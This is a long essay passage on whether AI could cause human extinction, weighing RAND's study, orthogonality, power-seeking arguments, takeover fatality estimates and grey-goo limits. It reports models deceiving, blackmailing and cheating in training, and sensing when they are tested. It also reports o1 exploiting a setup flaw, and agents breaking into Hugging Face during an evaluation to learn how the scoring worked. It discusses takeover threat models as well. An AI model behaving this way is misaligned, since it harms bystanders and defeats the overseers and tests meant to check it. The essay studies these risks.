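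The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, all commonly regarded as threats to human survival, and asked what AI might add to each.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. This makes Luuk's first route, in which a machine seizes dangerous systems that already exist, less threatening. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of such a system, and a machine that seized them could kill billions of people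 without ending the species.

Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An engineered pandemic might kill a larger share than any natural one, but some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to find another way to reach them. The report could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

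The team concluded that AI could not end humanity just by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people could move towards the poles. But deliberate geoengineering with much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the team's hypothesis, though the team could not say how AI would be instrumental in it.

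The report also warns that several disasters together could be more dangerous than any one alone. A small group of survivors would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe, so extinction might follow much later. RAND nevertheless thought none of its three scenarios would plausibly lead to extinction unless someone or something intended it, and that even then the obstacles would be great.

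The team concluded that AI would need all four of the following to succeed:

1. An objective to cause human extinction.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they would help it and not notice what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The fourth may be the hardest to acquire at present. According to the report, in the disease scenario the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, leaving the AI unable to pursue the survivors.

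The first requirement, that extinction would have to be deliberate, is more doubtful. It may hold for the three scenarios that RAND studied, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe would not require hostility or any explicit intention to harm people. A machine economy that altered the air or covered the farmland could kill everyone as a side effect. RAND did not examine that possibility, so its claim does not cover it.

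The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to three methods that people had thought of. Its more important objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after a German bombing raid on Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of a population of 9 million. The Observatory argues that once a machine had control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

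The distinction between taking control and killing everyone is a good one. RAND's count of how many people would survive an attack leaves it out, since survivors would not be safe if a hostile machine already governed them. The Dutch example is less convincing, because the German army was already fighting inside the country and most Dutch people could expect to live if they surrendered. People who believed that surrender meant death would have far more reason to resist. A machine would also need soldiers, robots or other willing people to carry out its orders.

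One commenter on the reply complained that it gave no concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that past genocides showed how easily a government can kill people once it controls them, even with simple technology. That is a reasonable answer about what happens after a takeover, but it doesn't explain how a machine would achieve one. RAND's study is therefore most useful for judging a sudden attack by a machine that does not yet rule anything, and offers much less reassurance about a machine that people have gradually put in charge.

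Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies stopping AI development, because people highly value its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety. The first three would help whether the danger came from AI or from people. His view on stopping development is a judgement about how much risk is worth accepting, and studying whether AI could kill everyone can't settle that.

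### What would narrow the dispute

Both sides could learn from repeating the novice trial with current models and more participants, which would show whether AI advice now produces better physical results. The tasks would have to be easy enough, or the trial long enough, for more than a few people to finish. Comparing experienced scientists working with and without AI would be even more informative, since a machine with money could hire them.

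Researchers could also compare how many physical experiments AI and human teams need to make the same discovery. If AI routinely needed a hundredth as many, Pinker's objection would be much weaker. But if it needed nearly as many as humans do, a million extra copies of the AI would mostly be waiting for results unless someone built more laboratories.

Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy, access to outside systems and institutional safeguards among the factors that determine how severe a catastrophe would be. Researchers could study some of these in simulated organisations, for example by checking whether an AI can get approval it should not have. If it can, the test has revealed a real weakness in the safeguards, but a result showing that the safeguards held would be less conclusive, because a later system might be better at deceiving the people in the test, or might recognise the test and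 behave well.

These tests might not bring the two sides to agree. daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to reach common ground with forecasters who expect rapid change, because the two groups make different assumptions about how technology affects society. Yudkowsky and Soares can always say that a superintelligence would find a method nobody had tested, and their critics can answer that appealing to an unknown method is no evidence that one exists. Neither reply is unreasonable, and more data about present-day AI would not fully answer either.

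Both sides could agree that it matters how long machines could keep running without people, because even a superintelligence would need electricity and spare parts. Engineers could estimate how long a data centre and its power supply would last without staff, and how much mining, chip-making and repair work robots can already do. As long as machines could run unattended for only weeks or months, a machine that killed everyone would soon stop working too. If robots could maintain the whole supply chain, that reason for keeping people alive would no longer apply.

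## Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone does not require it to hate people. In outline, it runs:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any goal, so it may not care whether humans live.
2. Almost any goal would give it a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources.
3. Humans could interfere with it, and their bodies and their planet contain resources it could use.
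4. So, unless something restrains it, it will kill everyone.

The argument also assumes that the machine could kill everyone if it tried, which many people doubt. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares defends a short version of the argument, borrowing Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

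The first premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues as an end in itself. The usual example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might turn the whole Earth into paperclips, including people, and greater intelligence would only make it better at this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the idea with the philosopher David Hume, who argued that reason serves the passions and cannot produce one by itself. On this view, a machine could know everything about human happiness without having it as a goal.

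*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers sometimes defend the claim that an intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, then proceed as if they had shown that it probably would. The criticism is fair, because a superintelligence's likely goals depend on how people train it, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover training. Similarly, a programmer could write a chess engine that tries to lose, but we can infer very little from that about the engines people actually use. The thesis does mean, however, that developers can't ignore the problem in the hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine will choose good goals for itself.

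*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence always comes with values. This seems right about animals, but those values need not include concern for people. A crocodile has values too, and it may still attack a swimmer. A machine whose training resembled evolution might also care more about its own survival, which would make it more dangerous. A better reason for hope is that language models learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it, though they would probably pick up human faults as well.

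The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argue that the case for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will escape human control assumes general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and give it up, so a machine that exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would escape human control. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any human but have no information about the world beyond the board.

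The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a machine could reflect on its goal and still keep it. He points out that the machine needs a standard to compare two goals, and the only standard it has is the goal it already holds. If the paperclip machine considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be making paperclips. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first machine adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first machine would then switch goals because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

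This is a good answer to the charge of ambiguity, because one machine could have every human ability to reason about ethics and use it to make paperclips, just as a skilled con artist may understand kindness very well without being kind. But Häggström's reply assumes that the machine has one clear final goal. Most people have several vague, conflicting aims, and thinking about them sometimes changes them. Häggström regards this as human confusion that a superintelligence would not share. He may be dismissing the possibility too quickly, because today's most capable systems learn largely from text written by people with such aims.

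The remaining hope is that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and obey them. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because it requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards the first claim, but respondents were almost evenly divided over whether moral judgements necessarily motivate anyone. In everyday life, such judgements often seem not to motivate people enough, since many who think that eating meat is wrong still eat it.

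Even if all three claims were true, people might not survive. Bostrom considered a case in which pleasure was the only thing of value. A perfectly moral machine would then turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient arrangement. He suggested a compromise in which people kept the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe was used to produce pleasure. Anyone who relies on a machine's moral insight must therefore also hope that the true morality favours keeping humans.

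### Reasons to survive and gather resources

The second premise, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. A machine whose goal is to cure a disease cannot do so if someone switches it off. Money and computing power would help its research. It would also resist a change to its goal, because it would then stop working on the cure. The same applies to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

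Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified example, an agent can go left, where someone switches it off, or right, where it can choose among three other final states. The four states have different rewards, assigned at random. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent does best by going right in three cases out of four. With 99 states on the right, that rises to 99 cases out of 100. An agent with a randomly chosen goal will therefore usually do best by keeping its options open, which means staying switched on.

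In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, Thorstad, who also doubts the intelligence explosion, argues that such results fall well short of showing that real AI systems would disempower humanity. Developers do not choose goals at random, and the theorem describes agents that pursue their goals perfectly, which trained systems do not. "Power" in the mathematics also means little more than having many options, so it covers both a robot that prefers to stay switched on and one that overthrows a government. Most people want to stay alive and would like more money, but few try to take over the world. Turner himself has since warned against using the theorem to predict what training will produce.

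People who seek money mostly obey the law, in part because others would stop them if they didn't. A superintelligence that could defeat everyone else would have less reason to hold back. So instrumental convergence becomes more worrying as a machine becomes more powerful, though it doesn't establish how strongly a machine would pursue the things that power brings.

### Amodei's objections

Amodei (2026), who runs a company that builds such systems, thinks some of them might kill everyone but rejects the claim that they inevitably will. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

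Amodei argues that training models to obey does not guarantee that a superintelligence could not make that choice, because trained models have already deceived people, blackmailed them and cheated. He also disputes the pessimists' argument that a model trained to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs will learn that power helps with all of these tasks and acquire a general habit of seeking it. He considers this a vague argument that people have mistaken for a proof, and says it assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal by whatever means work. He writes that Anthropic's research has found models to be much more complicated. They pick up many humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and later training selects among these personas. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that it does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

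Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference, in a passage quoted by a commenter on the critical review *On the adolescence of technology*. He and others use the example of a machine that wants only paperclips because a single goal is easier to explain. A machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would have just as much use for resources. The commenter adds that if the value of each thing levels off at a different rate, the machine will eventually devote nearly everything in the universe to the one whose value levels off most slowly.

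Yudkowsky is right about the appetite for resources, but a machine with a hundred goals is more likely than a machine with one to have some goal that living humans would satisfy. If a small share of its resources is enough to get most of the value from that goal, the machine can use the rest for its other goals. Messy, humanlike motives of the kind Amodei describes would therefore do little to rule out a takeover, but they would improve people's chances of surviving one.

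Amodei also accepts a more moderate version of the danger, in which models develop strange behaviour for many reasons and some of it is persistent and destructive. A model might imitate science fiction it has read in which AIs rebel. It might decide that people deserve to die because of how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where it must eliminate the other players. None of these possibilities depends on instrumental convergence. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

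That sequence of events looks more like a person behaving badly because others think they are bad than a calculation about resources. It supports Amodei's view that nobody can predict a model's behaviour from general principles alone. On this view, developers can't be sure of safety any more than pessimists can be sure of disaster. Tests before release may not settle the matter, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of another model so that it believed nobody was testing it, it behaved worse.

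### What the Hugging Face attack shows

Current AI systems sometimes go well beyond the limits people had in mind when pursuing a task. In 2024, OpenAI gave its model o1 a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. As Yudkowsky recounts in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the model scanned the network, found a mistake in the setup that gave it control of the target, and started a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the answer. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that companies that train models to solve hard problems will also train them to be relentless. However, the model was still doing what the testers had asked, and it did no damage.

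In a far more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. After a brief independent investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scoring system worked.

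The incident partly fits the second premise. Without being given a general desire for power, agents with a narrow task sought information and access far outside it, cooperated to get them, and harmed a bystander along the way. But METR links their behaviour to the evaluation, not to survival, lasting control or a wish to hurt people. The agents were also taking part in a hacking test, so their attempts at hacking are less surprising than they would have been in a task such as planning a holiday.

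It is therefore better evidence of how far agents will go for an intermediate goal than of what they would want if nothing restrained them. That is still a reason for concern, because a high score is a goal that leaves out human welfare.

### Takeover without extinction

If AI systems took over, they would have to decide what to do with eight billion people, and under the third premise they would have two reasons to kill them.

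The first reason a superintelligence might kill everyone is that people might interfere with it. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replies that a machine civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using modest resources even compared with those needed to feed them. People would be most dangerous to the machines during the takeover and soon afterwards, when a weak system might not be able to secure its position without killing them.

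The second reason is that people use resources, and its strength depends on how much a superintelligence would give up by sparing them. Machines might one day surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth would reduce the energy they collect by less than a billionth. At the Earth's distance from the Sun (d, about 150 million kilometres), sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius of 6,371 kilometres. It therefore intercepts πR²/(4πd²) of the Sun's light, or roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion.

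Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because it would have so much else to use. Yudkowsky replies that it would still need a reason to give up even a small amount. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77, but his wealth doesn't give him a reason to send $77 to anyone who asks. Similarly, a superintelligence with no interest in people would do slightly better by taking the Earth's sunlight. One that wanted people to live would spare them even if the solar system were small, since eight billion human bodies run on only about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

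Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could pay for their sunlight by trading. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, it works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

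This calculation compares trading with leaving the other country alone, but omits the option of taking its land. A superintelligence could probably use the Earth's sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than people could ever produce for it. If so, it would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

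### How much concern would be enough

Yudkowsky's point about Arnault is correct, but sparing humanity would take so little of an AI's resources that a very weak motive would be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes this case in a reply to Soares. He guesses that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano knows of no plausible account of how an AI's mind might work that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care about people at all.

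A machine might also spare people out of caution or as part of a trade. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive, or who would treat it as it had treated its makers. It might suspect that its victory was a simulation set up to test its behavior. These ideas sound far-fetched, and each may well be wrong, but they wouldn't have to be very convincing to justify spending a billionth of the machine's resources on sparing people.

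Soares is not persuaded, because he thinks getting a machine to care even slightly about people, in a way that survives as it grows more intelligent, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full. He adds that a machine that cared about something close to humans might replace them with something it liked better, and compares this with people who want to protect nature but would redesign it to stop wild animals suffering. This is a serious objection, because most things that resemble humans in some respect are not humans. A slight dislike of people would also take as few resources to act on as a slight fondness, as Christiano recognises.

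In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt tries to quantify these possibilities. He assumes that AIs whose goals seriously conflict with their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He counts the result as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimates |
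|---|---|---|
| Machine industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average |
| AIs actively want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of killing many |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not already killed everyone | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | Kills about 50% of people on average |

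The averages include outcomes in which almost nobody dies and outcomes in which everyone does. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the individual figures deserve little weight. His reasoning for the first row is more useful. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were in a hurry or competing with one another. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 per cent that a slight motive would save people from the AIs' industrial activity.

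One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12 per cent instead of 85 lowers the chance that such concern would save people from about 70 per cent to about 10. Two people can therefore agree about the resources needed to spare humanity, and about almost everything else in the calculation, but reach very different conclusions about whether humanity would survive. The chance of concern matters most to the result, and neither person has much evidence about it.

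Survival might also be much worse than it sounds. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter, which would take more than storing scans of their brains. Greenblatt points out that a machine with only a very weak motive to keep humans alive might choose one of the options that take fewer resources, sparing humans from extinction but destroying nearly all other life.

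### Deaths that nobody intends

Machines could make the Earth uninhabitable without aiming to harm anything on it. Christiano considers a wrecked climate a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. The machines' industry could overheat the planet, for example, since nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat.

People currently use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much. Energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to match that. At 2 per cent growth a year, this would take more than 400 years. If machines built more machines and doubled energy use every year, it would take less than 13 years.

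The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. Doubling the heat it has to radiate therefore multiplies that temperature by the fourth root of two, or about 1.19. The table applies this rule to today's average surface temperature of about 15 °C, or 288 kelvin.

| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
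|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.4 °C |
| 8 | 4% | 3 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 12 | 68% | 40 °C |
| 13 | 137% | 69 °C |

Waste heat would hardly matter for most of the doublings. Eight doublings would warm the planet by about 3 °C, and five more would make it too hot for any animal or plant to survive. With a doubling every year, people would have only a few years between noticing the problem and dying from the heat.

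The table probably understates the warming, because it assumes that the atmosphere keeps trapping the same share of heat. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, and climate models suggest that at around 280 to 300 it could no longer lose heat fast enough to keep its oceans. Machines would raise the total to that level after ten or eleven doublings. Heat-loving microbes, some of which can grow at 122 °C, would long outlive people, but even they need liquid water. If the planet went without oceans for long enough, everything might die except, perhaps, some microbes deep underground.

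The danger depends on where the energy comes from. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they could not produce this much extra heat. Machines would have to use something like nuclear fusion, or collect sunlight in space and beam it down. They would also have good reasons to stop adding heat. Computers are harder to cool in warmer surroundings, and factories in space would have plenty of sunlight without heating a planet. A single superintelligence in control of everything would probably move its industry off the Earth well before the thirteenth doubling.

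Several competing machines might not keep the Earth livable, because any that paused to move would fall behind. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the machines' growth by about a month. That delay could decide a war, though it would matter little to a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it.

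### Lovelock's machines

The scientist James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help regulate the Earth's climate, thought machines would join in preserving life to keep the planet cool. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon think thousands of times faster than people and would regard them somewhat as people regard plants. But he expected these beings to stay on the Earth, where too much heat would threaten them as well as us.

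Lovelock was probably right that machines would want to keep cool, but they might not need living things to do it. Plants and plankton cool the Earth mainly by helping to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Over long periods this offsets the Sun's brightening of about 1 per cent every 100 million years. Machines that could build on a planetary scale could remove carbon dioxide themselves or put reflectors in space. Plants and plankton also couldn't do much about waste heat from fusion, because removing carbon dioxide would help only up to a point.

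The argument works better for an early period, before machines have built a substitute for the biosphere, when they would be foolish to damage it. But it gives them more reason to protect plankton and forests than people, because the biosphere cooled the Earth for billions of years before humans existed, and humans have recently been warming it. Machines that followed Lovelock's reasoning could keep the living world and get rid of humans, which is the reverse of Greenblatt's shelter.

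### Losing the means to live

People might also lose control without any machine seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content. If AI did nearly all of this work, companies and governments could prosper while people did badly, and would have less reason to look after them.

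Each change could make the others harder to reverse, and none would require an attack on the public. A company that replaced its staff with AI might undercut its rivals, leaving them little choice but to do the same. Companies that grew rich could press governments to remove restrictions, and governments that relied on their taxes would tend to agree. Voters might object, but they could no longer strike, and a state with automated police would have less to fear from protests.

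For this to end in extinction, people would have to lose the means to live as well as their influence. That could happen if machines outbid people for land, as Moravec predicted, and farmland became worth more as a site for data centres than for growing food. Working horses are a rough precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and cars did their work more cheaply, so breeders stopped replacing them, although no one set out to get rid of them.

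Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. If machines made the economy a thousand times larger, a tax of 0.1 per cent would raise as much as the whole world earns today, so supporting everyone would be cheap. But someone would have to keep collecting and distributing the tax after governments had stopped depending on the people who received it. Countries that depend on oil income have faced a milder version of this problem. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has saved much of the income for its citizens, while the rulers of some other oil-producing countries have kept much of it for themselves.

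Kulveit and colleagues have identified a real weakness in plans that focus on preventing a rebellion, because perfectly obedient machines could still make most people unnecessary. In their scenario, extinction is less certain than powerlessness, because it would be slow and some people would presumably own the machines and want to stay alive. Those owners might keep a small population going for a very long time, unless they too handed over so many decisions that the machines no longer took instructions from anyone.

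## How fast self-replicating nanotechnology could consume the biosphere

In the best-known scenario for the end of all biological life, not only humanity, microscopic machines feed on living things and copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler described such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Nobody has built one, and chemists dispute whether anyone could. But if they existed, physics would limit how fast they could spread.

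### Assemblers and doubling

Drexler's basic device is the assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds objects by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions. The nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle reprint his description in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A tape carries the instructions, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm bonds them to whatever it is building. Such a short arm could move very quickly. Drexler assumed a million movements a second, which he considered slow for an arm that size, like a human arm moving about once a minute.

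An assembler becomes a replicator when it has everything needed to copy the whole system, including the tape. Drexler added more arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a small computer, and estimated the total at fewer than 150 million atoms. He then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide.

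If a machine and all its copies each make a new copy every 1,000 seconds, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours, reaching 2³⁶, or about 69 billion machines. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so all 69 billion machines would weigh less than two milligrams. Doubling is dangerous because the population stays tiny for most of its history. Their total mass would reach a tonne after about 18 hours and 10¹⁵ kg, roughly the dry mass of everything alive, after 29 hours. Less than three hours earlier, it would have been a thousandth of that.

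Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, and the Sun and all its planets four hours later, if the bottle of chemicals he imagined them floating in didn't run dry long before. Even so, he warned that tough replicators able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this "grey goo" to emphasise that machines able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass. The technical name is ecophagy, and Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

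### Materials, distance and energy

Joy's article in *Wired* prompted Robert Freitas to write *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), a detailed calculation of how fast ecophagy could happen. His smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. He thought that if its arms moved much faster, they would overheat and make too many mistakes. One such machine and its copies would convert the biosphere in about 109 doublings, or three hours. Freitas gets about two hours by assuming that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. He then considers what would slow the machines down.

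Self-replicating nanomachines would need the right materials to copy themselves. Living things are about 23 per cent carbon by weight, so machines made mostly of carbon could reach at most about that share of the biosphere's mass. The designs of the time also used sulphur, which is scarce in living things, and the shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower. Engineers might avoid this by choosing other elements.

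Machines released in one place and carried by the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to cover the Earth. If they were released from a million sites about 20 kilometres apart, they would take only 40 minutes. Freitas therefore concluded that distance would not stop a well-prepared attacker.

The machines could use living matter as both building material and fuel. Land holds about 10 kg of living matter per square metre, containing around 10⁸ joules of usable energy, about as much as strong sunlight delivers to the same area in ten days. Diamond-like machines contain more energy than the food they would be made from, so the machines might run short of energy before converting everything. The organisms would still die, but some of their carbon would then end up in the air as carbon dioxide.

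Very slow replicators would instead have to outpace the regrowth of plants. Freitas estimates that this would require removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year.

### The heat of eating everything

Freitas treats heat as the most restrictive limit. Rearranging carbon-rich molecules releases energy. He uses Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, which assumes that the designers made no special effort to save energy. That is about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. If the machines worked too fast, they would boil or burn the biomass they were consuming.

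Freitas puts the mass of the biosphere, including its water, at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. If the machines took 20 months, they would release about 19 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet would have to be about 4 °C warmer to radiate that much extra heat, a rise that Freitas took to be close to the smallest that climate scientists would notice immediately.

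He probably overestimated the heat. He applied the 100 megajoules to the whole biosphere, although by his own reckoning less than a quarter of it could become machines. The dry mass of living things is a better starting point:

- 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ joules per kg = 10²³ joules
- 20 months is about 5.3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the average power is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts
- The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so this is roughly 4 watts per square metre

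That is nearly a hundred times all the power people now use, and about as much extra heat as the planet would retain at first if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It would warm the surface by about 1 °C without feedbacks, and by perhaps 3 °C once water vapour and other feedbacks had taken effect. The oceans would delay much of this warming beyond the 20 months. Freitas's figure of 4 °C is therefore about the right order of magnitude, but too precise.

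### Speed and detection

The machines could finish sooner if they tolerated more warming or wasted less energy. The table uses Freitas's minimum times for the final doubling, when the machines consume the second half of the biosphere.

| Warming | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 39 °C | 6 to 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
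| 92 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

Freitas's total of seven months for the 19 °C case includes time for the earlier doublings, but his figure of 20 months does not. The last column describes machines close to a theoretical ideal, and he knew of no design that could achieve it.

The 20 months is therefore the time needed by replicators designed to avoid detection. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), a post to a mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney called this scenario absurd, since people would notice the loss of New York regardless of any change in temperature. He also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules. Plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take up, and a designer who wanted to hide the machines would try hard to save energy. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

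The heat limit is weaker still for machines that destroy living things without turning all of them into copies. Burning 10¹⁵ kg of dry biomass would release about 2 × 10²² joules. Releasing that heat over a little more than three weeks would produce 19 watts per square metre, the rate at which Freitas expected 4 °C of warming. Replicators that used most of the biosphere as fuel would make fewer copies of themselves but would still destroy every forest.

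Freitas expected the machines' heat to reveal them long before they consumed the biosphere. A kilogram of replicators copying itself every 100 seconds would give off a megawatt, so a tonne would be as conspicuous in infrared as a large power station. He recommended constant satellite surveillance for such hot spots. But the initial warning might be short, because a tonne with enough food within reach would become 50 million tonnes in about 43 minutes. By then the machines would have spread over a large area, though they would still amount to only about 0.001 per cent of the world's biomass. To keep the warming below 19 °C, they would then have to slow down, which would give defenders months to respond.

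Finney's strongest objection was that Freitas's defence would need more advanced technology than the attack. To protect plants and animals, Freitas proposed 10²¹ microscopic sentries that would enter and inspect every one of their cells about once a year. Together, the sentries would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. Finney replied that they would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, while Freitas's attacking replicators were less efficient than grass. He thought grey goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built the sentries.

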